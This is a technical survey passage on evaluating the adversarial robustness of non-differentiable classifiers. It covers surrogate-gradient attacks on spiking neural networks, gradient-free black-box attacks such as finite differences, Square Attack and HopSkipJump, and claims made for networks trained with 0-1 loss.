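Defense-GAN kept the highest accuracy, at 55%. The seventh method was a detector that its designers had not intended as a defence. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 5%. The two defences that relied on adversarial training, without gradient masking, kept accuracies of 47% and 15% at different perturbation limits, roughly as their designers had claimed.

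Thermometer encoding needs a stand-in that turns one pixel into several numbers. The true encoding with l levels has a 1 at level k if the pixel x exceeds k/l. The attack replaces that step with a ramp:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp has slope 1 for every level that the pixel has passed and slope 0 for the rest, so the pixel's substitute gradient is the sum of the loss gradients over the levels already passed. (The paper recovers the encoding by rounding the ramp down, but it should be up. A pixel of 0.66 gives 0.56 at the level 0.1, where the encoding has a 1.)

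The 30% in the table is lower than the 47% that adversarial training gives without the encoding, so the encoding did harm. Its designers had generated their training examples with their own attack for encoded images, which was weak. It left an encoded network without adversarial training at 50% accuracy, while BPDA left it at 0%. Training on those examples therefore taught the network to resist a weak attack.

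### Smoothing a jump

The k-winners-take-all defence has a gradient, but that gradient contains no information about a unit that is about to overtake one of the winners. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated it by estimating the slope of the loss from differences across many randomly perturbed copies of the image. Averaging over these copies captures jumps in the loss that the gradient at a single point misses.

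The simplest jump is a unit that outputs 0 while its input v is below a threshold ϑ and 1 from there on. Its slope is zero on both sides. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to v and averages, the output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope is

(1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(v − ϑ)² / (2σ²))

The attack's success now depends on σ. For a unit 0.05 below its threshold, σ = 0.1 gives a slope of 3.5, while σ = 0.01 gives about 0.0001, which is hardly more useful than zero. A very large σ gives every unit nearly the same slope, including units that no permitted change to the input could push across the threshold. No value of σ suits every unit, which is the main difficulty in attacking the non-differentiable networks that researchers work on most today.

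### How a spiking network computes

The units of a spiking neural network communicate in spikes. At each time step, a unit outputs 1 if it spikes and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers are interested in these networks because chips built for them use little energy. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which a spiking network used 168 times less energy per image than an ordinary network on MNIST, and 10 times less on CIFAR-10.

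The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a membrane potential V, which accumulates input and slowly drains away, and it fires when V reaches the threshold:

V[t] = αV[t−1] + Σ wᵢSᵢ[t] − ϑO[t−1]

O[t] = 1 if V[t] ≥ ϑ, otherwise 0

Here Sᵢ are the incoming spikes, wᵢ are their weights, O is the neuron's output, and α is the fraction of the potential kept from one step to the next. The last term lowers the potential after the neuron spikes. When α = 1, the potential doesn't leak, and the model reduces to a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

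Suppose a neuron with α = 0.9 and ϑ = 1 receives a constant input of 0.4 for four time steps. Its potential goes from 0.40 to 0.76 to 1.08, so it fires at the third step, and its potential then drops to 0.38. With an input of 0.41, it also fires only at the third step. The output is the same for both inputs, so the gradient is zero. With an input of 0.25, it doesn't fire at all. In this respect the neuron is a rounding step, and the network contains many thousands of these neurons, each used at every time step.

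Most recent networks use direct encoding, which presents an ordinary image unchanged at every step. Poisson encoding instead turns each pixel into random spikes, with the pixel's brightness as the probability of a spike. The straight-through estimator suits this encoder unusually well because the average of the spikes equals the pixel value, so the derivative of that average is 1.

There are two common ways to train a spiking network. One is to train an ordinary network, copy its weights to the spiking network and adjust them. The other is to train the spiking network directly by backpropagation, replacing the derivative of the threshold with a smooth function called a surrogate gradient. The surrogate gradient does the same job as the substitute in BPDA, so a directly trained spiking network already has a substitute gradient.

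Carlini's remark that anyone who can train a model can attack it therefore applies here. However, although training works reasonably well with many different surrogates, attacks are more sensitive to the choice. The finished network doesn't use the surrogate to classify images, so an attacker may not know which one its designers used, and is free to choose another.

### Seven surrogates, one network

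Xu and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. They attacked spiking networks with Auto-PGD, the single-model attack that AutoAttack calls APGD. They kept the real forward pass and changed only the surrogate in the backward pass, using seven surrogates from the training literature. If d is the distance of the potential from the threshold, the arctan surrogate is 1/(1 + π²d²) and the sigmoid surrogate is e⁻ᵈ/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)². The rectangle is constant near the threshold and zero elsewhere, the piecewise linear surrogate is a triangle, and the surrogate labelled erfc is the Gaussian curve derived above.

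Each test attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, with ε = 0.031. The table gives the percentage of these images still classified correctly after the attack, for two undefended VGG-16 networks, an undefended SEW-ResNet (a spiking residual network), and two defended networks. HIRE is a training method for spiking networks that adds crafted noise to the input, and DM is adversarial training with extra images from a diffusion model.

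| Surrogate used by the attacker | VGG-16, converted | VGG-16, trained directly | SEW-ResNet-18 | VGG-16 with HIRE | ResNet-18 with DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 5.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 44.6 |
| Piecewise linear | 6.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 45.5 |
| Erfc | 6.9 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 19.3 | 45.6 |
| Rectangle | 9.8 | 24.9 | 14.9 | 30.9 | 44.0 |
| Sigmoid | 58.3 | 21.2 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Fast sigmoid | 16.5 | 82.6 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 65.9 |
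| Piecewise exponential | 78.2 | 80.4 | 14.1 | 68.7 | 59.6 |

The directly trained VGG-16 still classifies 82.6% of these images correctly when the attacker uses the fast sigmoid substitute gradient, but only 5.4% when the attacker uses arctan. (The paper's table gives arctan a 94.6% success rate on this network, but its text says 64.6%.) Testing only with the fast sigmoid would make this network look like one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers.

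Arctan is a good surrogate to try first, but relying on it alone is not safe. The fast sigmoid was the worst surrogate against one VGG-16 but the best of the seven against another. An eighth surrogate, from spike-timing-dependent backpropagation, did even better against the HIRE network, leaving only 1.5% of images correctly classified. But against a CIFAR-100 network with the same defence, it left 32.0% correctly classified, while the piecewise linear surrogate left 4.1%. On ImageNet, the piecewise exponential was the strongest of the seven against an undefended spiking ResNet, though it was nearly useless against both VGG-16 networks.

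The width of the curve does not explain the order either. At d = 1, the arctan surrogate has fallen to 9% of its peak, the fast sigmoid to 40% and the sigmoid to 79%. The sigmoid is therefore the widest, but it is not the worst on the directly trained VGG-16.

Genuine robustness seems to narrow the spread. The DM network keeps about 44% under five of the seven surrogates, and a defence called Temporal Information Concentration keeps almost nothing under any of them. But these are shares of the images that the network classified correctly in the first place. The DM network's clean accuracy is 66.8%, so its robust accuracy is about 29%. Papers on spiking networks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors, and the conversion is

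robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A second comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that even the arctan surrogate can fail badly. They attacked a spiking ResNet converted from an ordinary one and running for five time steps. Four white-box attacks using arctan succeeded on at most 48.7% of images, while adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-20, with no access to the spiking network, succeeded on up to 98.3%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking. For a converted network, a transfer attack from an ordinary network of the same type is an obvious test that takes little compute. It is less useful against directly trained networks, since the same examples fooled a directly trained SEW-ResNet only 15.2% of the time.

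### Using several surrogates at once

If no surrogate is best everywhere, an evaluator can run attacks with several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) used such an ensemble attack in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, which proposes a way to transfer robustness from an ordinary network to a spiking one. The resulting robustness score can't be higher than the score under the single best surrogate, and it may be lower because different surrogates may succeed on different images.

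Xu and colleagues change surrogates during the attack. At each step, their Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack tries every surrogate in a list and keeps the one whose step raises the true loss most. They report that it succeeds up to three times as often as Auto-PGD on adversarially trained spiking networks, but they count only images that fool both networks in a pair, so the result doesn't measure the robust accuracy of either one. The attack is also limited to the surrogates in its list. Several other groups have tried to derive a better surrogate from the network itself.

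### Surrogates based on firing rates

In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested whether the timing of spikes carries information. They randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes in trained networks, which keeps the number of spikes the same. Accuracy depended mostly on the firing rate, since shuffling lowered it by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 75.4% on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of the data recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness.

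The attack, RGA for short, therefore ignores individual spikes on the backward pass. For each neuron it uses the average input current I and the firing rate r, and it needs only the slope of r as I grows. For a plain integrate-and-fire neuron that receives constant input, r rises in a straight line until the neuron fires at every step and is flat beyond that. Bu and colleagues found that many real neurons fell on the flat part, where the slope is zero, so they stretched the sloping part by a factor β:

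dr/dI = 1/(βϑ) for I between 0 and βϑ, and 0 elsewhere

They set β = 2. For leaky neurons, they added a gentle slope at low currents, where a constant input never makes the neuron fire and the true slope is again zero.

On a VGG-11 network with integrate-and-fire neurons, the one-step attack FGSM at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 86.3% of images with the training surrogate and 93.7% with RGA. Five-step PGD succeeded on nearly all images with either method (99.5% and 99.8%). RGA improved PGD more with Poisson encoding, raising its success rate from 51.9% to 57.1%. Using more time steps for the attack than for classification also helped with Poisson encoding, because it gives a steadier estimate of each firing rate.

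Bu and colleagues also used RGA to test an earlier finding, from small networks, that leaky neurons are naturally harder to attack than neurons without a leak. The earlier work attributed this to leaky neurons forgetting past input. Bu and colleagues trained six spiking VGG-11 networks with different amounts of leak, and an ordinary VGG-11 with quantised activations for comparison. Under FGSM with the training surrogate, the attack success rate on the spiking networks fluctuated around the ordinary network's rate, so some amounts of leak looked protective. Under RGA, the success rate was higher than the ordinary network's for all six, so the apparent protection depended on which surrogate the attacker used.

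### Surrogates fitted to the network

In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) start from the Gaussian slope given above. Their potential-dependent surrogate sets σ to the standard deviation of the membrane potentials while the network runs, so the curve is wider when the potentials are more spread out. Neurons spend most of their time below the threshold, so a curve centred on the threshold would put most of the gradient on neurons that aren't firing. Lun and colleagues shift the centre upwards by σ/2 to balance the two sides.

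The same ResNet-18 was trained six times with different surrogates, and each copy was then attacked with all six, using FGSM at ε = 8/255. On the copy trained with a rectangle of width 1, the success rate ranged from 27.2% with a narrower rectangle to 79.6% with the new surrogate, and was 52.4% with the surrogate used in training. Many papers use an attack with the training surrogate as the standard white-box test, but in these experiments it was the strongest of the six only on the copy trained with the new surrogate. On the copy trained with a triangle, attacking with the triangle succeeded about half as often as attacking with arctan.

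Much of this difference disappears with more steps. Against the undefended ResNet-18, PGD with the training surrogate already succeeded on 99.8% of images. The choice of surrogate matters more for networks that have some robustness, which are the ones people want to compare. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 90.65% clean accuracy, the success rates under PGD convert to these robust accuracies:

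| Surrogate used by the attacker | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 65.1% |
| RGA | 48.5% |
| HART, which combines firing rates with timing | 36.7% |
| Potential-dependent surrogate | 34.3% |

The same comparison shows that specialised attacks can fail badly. Against a spiking transformer trained on ImageNet, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images when it used the training surrogate, but on only 2.8% when it used RGA. RGA's neuron model evidently doesn't suit that architecture. A tester who ran only RGA because it was the newest attack would have concluded that the transformer was almost invulnerable.

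Some chips for spiking networks accept only binary input, so each pixel at each time step is 0 or 1, and the attacker can only flip it. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it predicts the effect of a flip poorly. Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidates. It takes the pixels with the largest helpful gradients, measures how flipping each one changes the loss, and keeps the flips that help. Once the image is misclassified, the attack undoes as many flips as possible, starting with the least useful. On CIFAR10-DVS, it succeeded on 82% of images with fewer than 800 flips, or about 0.24% of the input.

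### Adjusting each neuron during the attack

The newest method sets the width of the surrogate separately for every neuron, time step and image. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, begin with the dilemma about σ described above. A narrow surrogate is close to the true step but vanishes for neurons away from the threshold. They measure how far it has vanished at a distance d by the share of the curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than d. For their arctan surrogate with sharpness α (a different α from the leak), this is

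G(d) = (2/π) · arctan(παd/2)

G is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 as the gradient disappears. The paper proves that the average G along the attack stays below a chosen limit if α is at most a constant divided by the average distance from the threshold. With a limit of 0.5, the constant is about 0.64, so α is 6.4 for a neuron whose potential is typically 0.1 from the threshold and 0.64 for one that is typically 1 away. Using the largest α allowed makes each surrogate as sharp as it can be without losing its gradient. The attack keeps a running average of the distances and updates α at every step, and the tester tunes the constant for each model by search.

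They pair this with SA-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and a step size that adapts for each pixel, because ordinary PGD had not converged after hundreds of steps. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 100 steps by default. All five networks had some form of adversarial training.

| Network | Training surrogate, APGD | HART, APGD | Adaptive surrogate, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
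| Leaky neurons, standard adversarial training | 75.4% | 77.2% | 88.4% |
| Leaky neurons, with weight regularisation | 70.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Leaky neurons, with a penalty for dense gradients | 60.8% | 65.8% | 77.0% |
| Leaky neurons, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 66.3% | 70.6% | 79.6% |
| Parallel spiking neurons, standard adversarial training | 78.5% | 44.7% | 98.6% |

For the four networks with leaky neurons, the stronger attack raises every figure by 13 to 16 points but leaves the order unchanged. The ranking is the same under the weaker attack because that attack is weak in much the same way on all four. The fifth network uses a different kind of neuron, with no reset and no fixed threshold. HART makes it look far more robust than the others, but it has almost no robustness. HART's derivation assumes a particular neuron model, and the attack fails when the neuron doesn't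 fit that model.

On the first network, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.1% of images with the training surrogate, 84.0% with a single sharpness tuned for the attack, and 88.4% with the adaptive method, which uses a separate sharpness for each neuron. A tester who can't implement the adaptive method can get about two-thirds of the improvement by trying a range of sharpness values. With the adaptive method, the shape of the surrogate curve hardly matters any more, with success rates between 86.8% and 89.5% across five shapes.

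Wang and colleagues also found that RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate did worse than the training surrogate on most of their networks, contrary to the papers that introduced them. They attribute this to those papers comparing attacks over ten or fewer steps of PGD, which favours a surrogate that raises the loss quickly over one that raises it furthest. The new method isn't always the strongest either, since HART slightly beat it with Poisson encoding on CIFAR-10, by 63.6% to 62.8%. Attack success was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even these figures leave an attack gap of unknown size. Wang and colleagues published the method and its code at the CVPR conference in June 2026, and any earlier claim about a spiking network's robustness deserves another test.

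### Recent claims of robust spiking networks

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets, a type of spiking network, do about as well under attack as several published defences. It attributes this to sparse input gradients in networks that use integrate-and-fire neurons with an arctan surrogate. Most entries of these gradients are zero or close to it, so, the paper argues, an attacker gets less information from them.

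That is true of an attacker who follows this gradient. But the gradient comes from the surrogate, and a tester would also see a sparse gradient if the surrogate were too narrow for the network. Xu and colleagues' results are direct evidence against a strong form of the claim. Under the best surrogate, their undefended SEW-ResNet-18 still classified 79.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 0.0062, which does look resilient, but only 7.0% at ε = 0.031.

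The case for sparse gradients is stronger when sparsity is added to adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' table, the network trained with a penalty for dense gradients is the hardest of the five to attack. Its lead over standard adversarial training shrinks only from 14.6 points to 11.4 under the stronger attack. Sparsity may be providing some real robustness, or it may be hindering even the adaptive attack. A score-based attack on the same network, which needs no surrogate, would help show which.

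*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that neurons whose potential lies near the threshold limit the robustness of directly trained networks, since a small disturbance can change whether they fire. Its training method, TGO, targets those neurons, and the paper reports significant gains in what it calls "standard adversarial scenarios".

The reasoning is plausible, because a neuron far from its threshold takes a larger change to flip. But moving potentials away from the threshold also moves them into the region where every fixed surrogate is close to zero, so a gradient attack would get weaker even if the network were no harder to fool. A test with a fixed surrogate can't separate these two effects. The adaptive surrogate widens its curve as the potentials move away, so it is the more informative test for this kind of method.

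The same weakness affects adversarial training. Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial training for spiking networks usually generates its examples with five to ten steps of PGD and the training surrogate, which their results show is far from the strongest attack available. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding also used a weak attack in 2018, and the resulting network was less robust than one without the encoding. A spiking network trained against a stronger attack might be more robust than any in the table above, but each training step would take more computation.

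## Attacks that need no gradient

To attack through a substitute gradient, a tester needs the model's code and a good guess at a smooth replacement. Other attacks only need the model's answers, so they run on a decision tree or a rounding network exactly as they run on a smooth one. They usually cost many more queries, where a query means running the model once on one input. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, sort these attacks by what the attacker must see. The table below does the same and adds the usual cost:

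| Attack | What the attacker must see | Typical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, substitute trained on the original labels | Training data | None |
| Transfer, substitute trained on the target's labels | Some images and the target's labels for them | One for each of the substitute's training images, then none |
| Finite differences | Output scores | 200 to 800 per image for one step, about 8,000 for several |
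| NES and SPSA | Output scores | Two per random direction, usually thousands per image |
| Square Attack | Output scores | Up to 5,000 per image in AutoAttack |
| Boundary Attack | Predicted label | Tens of thousands per image or more |
| HopSkipJump and RayS | Predicted label | Thousands to tens of thousands per image |

### Transferring examples from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a differentiable model on the same task, attacks that model, and tries the results on the target. An attacker who can query the target proceeds as follows:

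1. Gather images of the kind the target classifies and record the target's label for each.
2. Train a differentiable substitute on these images and labels.
3. Make new images by moving the old ones along the substitute's gradient, record the target's labels for them, and retrain. Repeat for several rounds.
4. Run FGSM or PGD on the substitute and test every result on the target.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried a transfer attack on defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks a network's gradients. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks but succeeded when they computed the input changes on an undistilled substitute, however strong the distillation. Mahmood and colleagues ran transfer attacks on nine later defences, including k-winners-take-all, and found that seven gave less than 25%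 more security than an undefended network.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute may have different weaknesses from the target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that one of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded on 87.39% of ImageNet images against a standard network, but on only 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Matching the substitute to the target helps. Using adversarially trained substitutes raised the success rate of another attack, BASES, from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. Anyone testing a claim that a non-differentiable model is robust should therefore include at least one adversarially trained substitute.

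### Why finite differences fail on a rounded pixel

If the model returns scores, the attacker can calculate the loss and estimate its slope by nudging one pixel at a time. Write eᵢ for a change of 1 to pixel i alone and h for the probe size. The central finite difference is

gᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes two queries per input value (each pixel in each color channel), or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of queries by probing groups of pixels together. Their single-step attacks needed 200 to 800 queries per image. Their iterative attacks needed around 8,000 and succeeded on nearly all images against undefended networks.

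Now suppose the model rounds each pixel at 0.5. The two probes set pixel i to xᵢ + h and xᵢ − h. If both values are on the same side of 0.5, the model receives the same rounded image twice and returns the same scores, so the estimate is exactly zero. It can differ from zero only if

|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ h

With h = 0.001 and pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 0.2% of pixels are within h of the threshold, or one or two in an MNIST-sized image. Real MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1, so the attacker will often find none.

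Reducing h, the usual remedy for an inaccurate finite difference, makes this worse. When the probes straddle 0.5, the loss changes by a fixed amount J regardless of h, so the estimate is J/(2h), or 500J at h = 0.001. If pixel values are evenly spread, the average estimate is J for any h, but with a small h most of the individual estimates are zero and a few are very large.

For the two-pixel classifier with rounding and the image (0.6, 0.4), the finite-difference estimate of the gradient is (0, 0) when h = 0.05. When h = 0.15, the probes of the first pixel are 0.75 and 0.45, which round to 1 and 0 and give losses of 0.184 and 0.913. The estimate for that pixel is (0.184 − 0.913)/0.3 = −2.43, and the same calculation for the second pixel gives +0.85. One FGSM step at ε = 0.15 then produces (0.45, 0.55), which the classifier gets wrong.

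### Choosing the probe size

For a model that rounds each pixel once, h = ε is the natural choice because the probes then pick out exactly the pixels that the attacker can flip, which are those within ε of the threshold. A smaller h misses some of them.

A larger h also picks out pixels that the attacker can't flip. This does little harm under an L-infinity limit, where each pixel has its own allowance and moving one in vain leaves the others' allowances unchanged. Under L2 or L0, pixels share the allowance, so the attack wastes part of it. If the model rounds to several levels, a wide probe may cross more than one threshold and even return the wrong sign. A larger h also makes estimates less accurate in smooth parts of the model, because the error of a central difference grows with h². A probe ten times as wide has about a hundred times the error.

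Steps inside the network are harder to handle, because the attacker doesn't know how far each unit is from its threshold. If a unit switches when a weighted sum a of the pixels crosses zero, a probe that changes one pixel by h changes a by h|wᵢ|, while an attack that moves every pixel by ε can change it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 784 equal weights and h = ε, the attack can have 784 times the effect of the probe. Many units that the attack could switch will therefore not respond when pixels are probed one at a time.

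The tester should try several probe sizes, record what share of the estimates are non-zero, and keep the size that gives the lowest accuracy under attack. Choosing the lowest accuracy can't make the model look less robust than it is, because the tester confirms every adversarial example on the real model.

### Random directions and random search

NES (natural evolution strategies) and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) probe all the pixels at once. For n random directions u₁ to uₙ, the estimate is

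g ≈ (1/2nh) × the sum over k of [ L(x + h·uₖ) − L(x − h·uₖ) ] · uₖ

NES draws the entries of each uₖ from a Gaussian distribution, while SPSA sets each entry to +1 or −1. Changing all the pixels at once makes hidden steps easier to detect. In the example with 784 equal weights, a random direction typically changes the sum a by 28 times as much as a probe of a single pixel. NES estimates the slope of the loss after Gaussian smoothing, the same smoothing that gives a step its substitute gradient, so h must be wide enough for the same reason σ had to be.

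The estimate is noisy because the effect of each pixel is mixed with the effects of all the others. If all pixels matter about equally, the noise in one entry of the estimate is roughly √(number of pixels / number of directions) times the entry itself. With 100 directions on an MNIST image, the noise is about 2.8 times the entry. Bhagoji and colleagues tried SPSA and found their finite differences more effective.

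*GenAttack* does not estimate a gradient. It keeps a population of changed images, combines and mutates the best ones, and repeats. According to *GenAttack* (2018), many attacks that estimate gradients "cannot be directly applied" to models with non-differentiable input transformations. That is true when the probe is small, but the two-pixel example with h = 0.15 shows that it is too strong as a general claim.

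Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, is also a random search. Its L-infinity version works like this:

1. Change every pixel by +ε or −ε, in vertical stripes.
2. Pick a square at random and reset the change inside it to +ε or −ε.
3. Keep the new version if it brings the model closer to an error, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat, making the squares smaller as the search goes on.

Square Attack suits rounded inputs because it has no probe size. It tests each pixel at the edge of the permitted range, so any pixel within ε of its rounding threshold flips as soon as the search moves it toward that threshold. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), Square Attack was also stronger than SPSA on differentiable networks.

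All these methods need scores that respond to small improvements. A model that returns only 0 or 1, or the votes of a few ensemble members, can give the attack no feedback for long stretches of the search, even if the attack would succeed with finer scores.

### Searching along the decision boundary

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label, so coarse scores don't affect them. They start from an image that the model already gets wrong, often random noise, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The original image counts as non-robust at ε if the final distance between the two is at most ε.

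Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, takes a random step at roughly constant distance from the original image, then a small step towards it. If the model still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it tries another direction. Most of the images it tries provide little information, so the attack needs many queries.

HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses its queries to find out which way the boundary faces. Each round has three steps:

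1. Do a binary search on the line between the current wrong image and the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Add many small random changes to this image. Average the changes, counting each as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it's right. The average points into the region of errors.
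3. Take a step in that direction and start again. For L2 the attack scales the average to length 1, and for L-infinity it uses only the signs, as *Back in Black* (2021) sets out.

*Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump beats Boundary Attack on defended MNIST models when both use the same number of queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) describes an alternative attack that estimates direction with less variance. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT used about the same number of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original input.

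Rounding slows HopSkipJump but doesn't stop it. At a typical boundary point of a model that rounds its inputs, just one pixel is exactly at its threshold. Small random changes flip only that pixel, so the average contains information about one pixel out of hundreds and noise about the rest. The L-infinity version then moves all the other pixels in random directions. Larger random changes in step 2 flip more pixels, so their size must be chosen as carefully as h.

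RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, needs no such setting. It represents a direction as a list of +1s and −1s, one per pixel, and uses binary search to find how far the image must move in that direction before the label changes. It then reverses the signs of the whole list, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance. One query at the current best distance is enough to reject most reversals.

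### Networks trained with 0-1 loss

A research group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology has claimed since 2020 that a certain kind of non-differentiable network is naturally hard to attack. The network has one hidden layer of 20 units, each of which outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. Its score is

s(x) = wᵀ · sign(Wᵀx + W₀) + w₀

and the predicted label, +1 or −1, is the sign of s(x). Training minimises the 0-1 loss, which is simply the share of training images the network gets wrong:

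(1/2n) × the sum over the training images of [ 1 − sign(yᵢ · s(xᵢ)) ]

The loss penalizes a slightly misclassified image as much as a badly misclassified one. The group expected this to help because, with ordinary losses, a few badly misclassified images can shift the decision boundary to the wrong place.

*On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) describes a network that is trained by trial and error because neither its units nor its loss has a usable gradient. In each of 1,000 rounds, the method takes a random 75% of the data, tries a small change to each of a random set of weights, and keeps the change that removes the most errors. Different runs give different networks, so the final model takes a majority vote of the networks from 32 runs.

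The group's main test was a transfer attack. The substitute had two hidden layers of 200 smooth units, and the attacker trained it over 20 rounds on the target's labels, starting from 200 test images. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, gave these accuracies for tasks with two classes:

| Data | ε | 0-1 network, clean | 0-1 network, attacked | Smooth network, clean | Smooth network, attacked |
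|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0625 | 86% | 59% | 89% | 6% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.0625 | 82% | 61% | 82% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 0.0625 | 77% | 57% | 73% | 28% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 43% |

The difference on photographs is large with ten classes as well as with two. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues found a gap of 24 points after the attack, although the two models had almost the same clean accuracy (46.4% and 47.4%). The two-class figures look better than they are, because a model that gives every image the same label scores about 50% on two equally common classes under any attack. The 59% is only about 9 points above that.

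On MNIST the advantage disappears. Xue and colleagues explain that the digits 0 and 1 are so easy to separate that many boundaries make no errors, and training stops at the first one it finds, which may lie very close to one class. On simulated data of this kind, a linear 0-1 model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after one round of the attack, while a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary midway between the classes, stayed at 100%.

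### What an attacker with full knowledge could do

The transfer results show that examples made for smooth networks often don't fool 0-1 networks. But an attacker who knows the weights doesn't need a smooth network or even a gradient. If a hidden unit has weights w and weighted sum a, the sum can change sign once ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) exceeds |a|, and the attacker can calculate this for every unit.

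An attacker who knows the weights of the linear version of the model can defeat it without a gradient. Xue and colleagues used the weights of a single linear 0-1 model to choose which way to shift each CIFAR-10 pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.0625 reduced the model's accuracy from 81.1% to 0.8%.

For the network with a hidden layer, the white-box attack targeted one hidden unit at a time and stopped at the first error. This left 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% on MNIST. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary smooth network lowered accuracy further, to 63.7% and 42.3%. The white-box attack is evidently weak, since it never combines changes aimed at different units. The paper leaves a stronger white-box attack as an open problem.

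In a later test, Xue and Roshan (2023), in *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks*, used PGD to attack four kinds of network on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The 0-1 networks kept 31% accuracy, while the other three kinds fell to nearly 0%. One of the three also had sign activations but was trained with the straight-through estimator, and another had smooth units but was trained without gradients. Xue and Roshan conclude that the protection comes from the 0-1 loss.

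Another possible reading is that the same PGD attack is weaker on a 0-1 network than on a network trained with the straight-through estimator. PGD can attack a sign activation only through a substitute gradient. Straight-through training fits the weights to that gradient, while a 0-1 network is trained without one. A poor choice of substitute gradient made fragile spiking networks look robust in the same way. *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks* (Xue, 2021), a dissertation on these models, also used only 20 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, which is few for an attack with a substitute gradient. The 31% accuracy is already below the 50% that a model ignoring its input would get.

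Decision-based attacks would avoid this problem, but the group ran them on very few images. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, used both Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on one CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the smallest L2 change each attack found in ten runs:

| Attack | Smooth network | Binarised network (sign activations, trained by gradient) | 0-1 network |
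|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.33 | 2.72 | 10.58 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.44 | 0.82 | 2.21 |

The 0-1 network appears eight times as robust as the smooth one under Boundary Attack and five times as robust under HopSkipJump. Boundary Attack overestimated the distance by a factor of at least 3.0 for the smooth network and at least 4.8 for the 0-1 network, so the weaker attack also exaggerated the difference between them. HopSkipJump may still be overestimating both distances. On four more images, its distances averaged 0.86 for the smooth network and 2.23 for the 0-1 network, though the 0-1 network was slightly easier to fool on one of them.

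The most recent results are for text. The TextFooler attack replaces important words with similar ones, guided by the model's output probabilities. In *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, Xue and Roshan (2024) used it against ensembles of eight models that classify by vote. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 82% to 51% for ensembles of 0-1 networks and from 85% to 0% for ensembles of smooth networks. On MR, a collection of short film reviews, the accuracy of the 0-1 ensembles fell from 74% to 14%.

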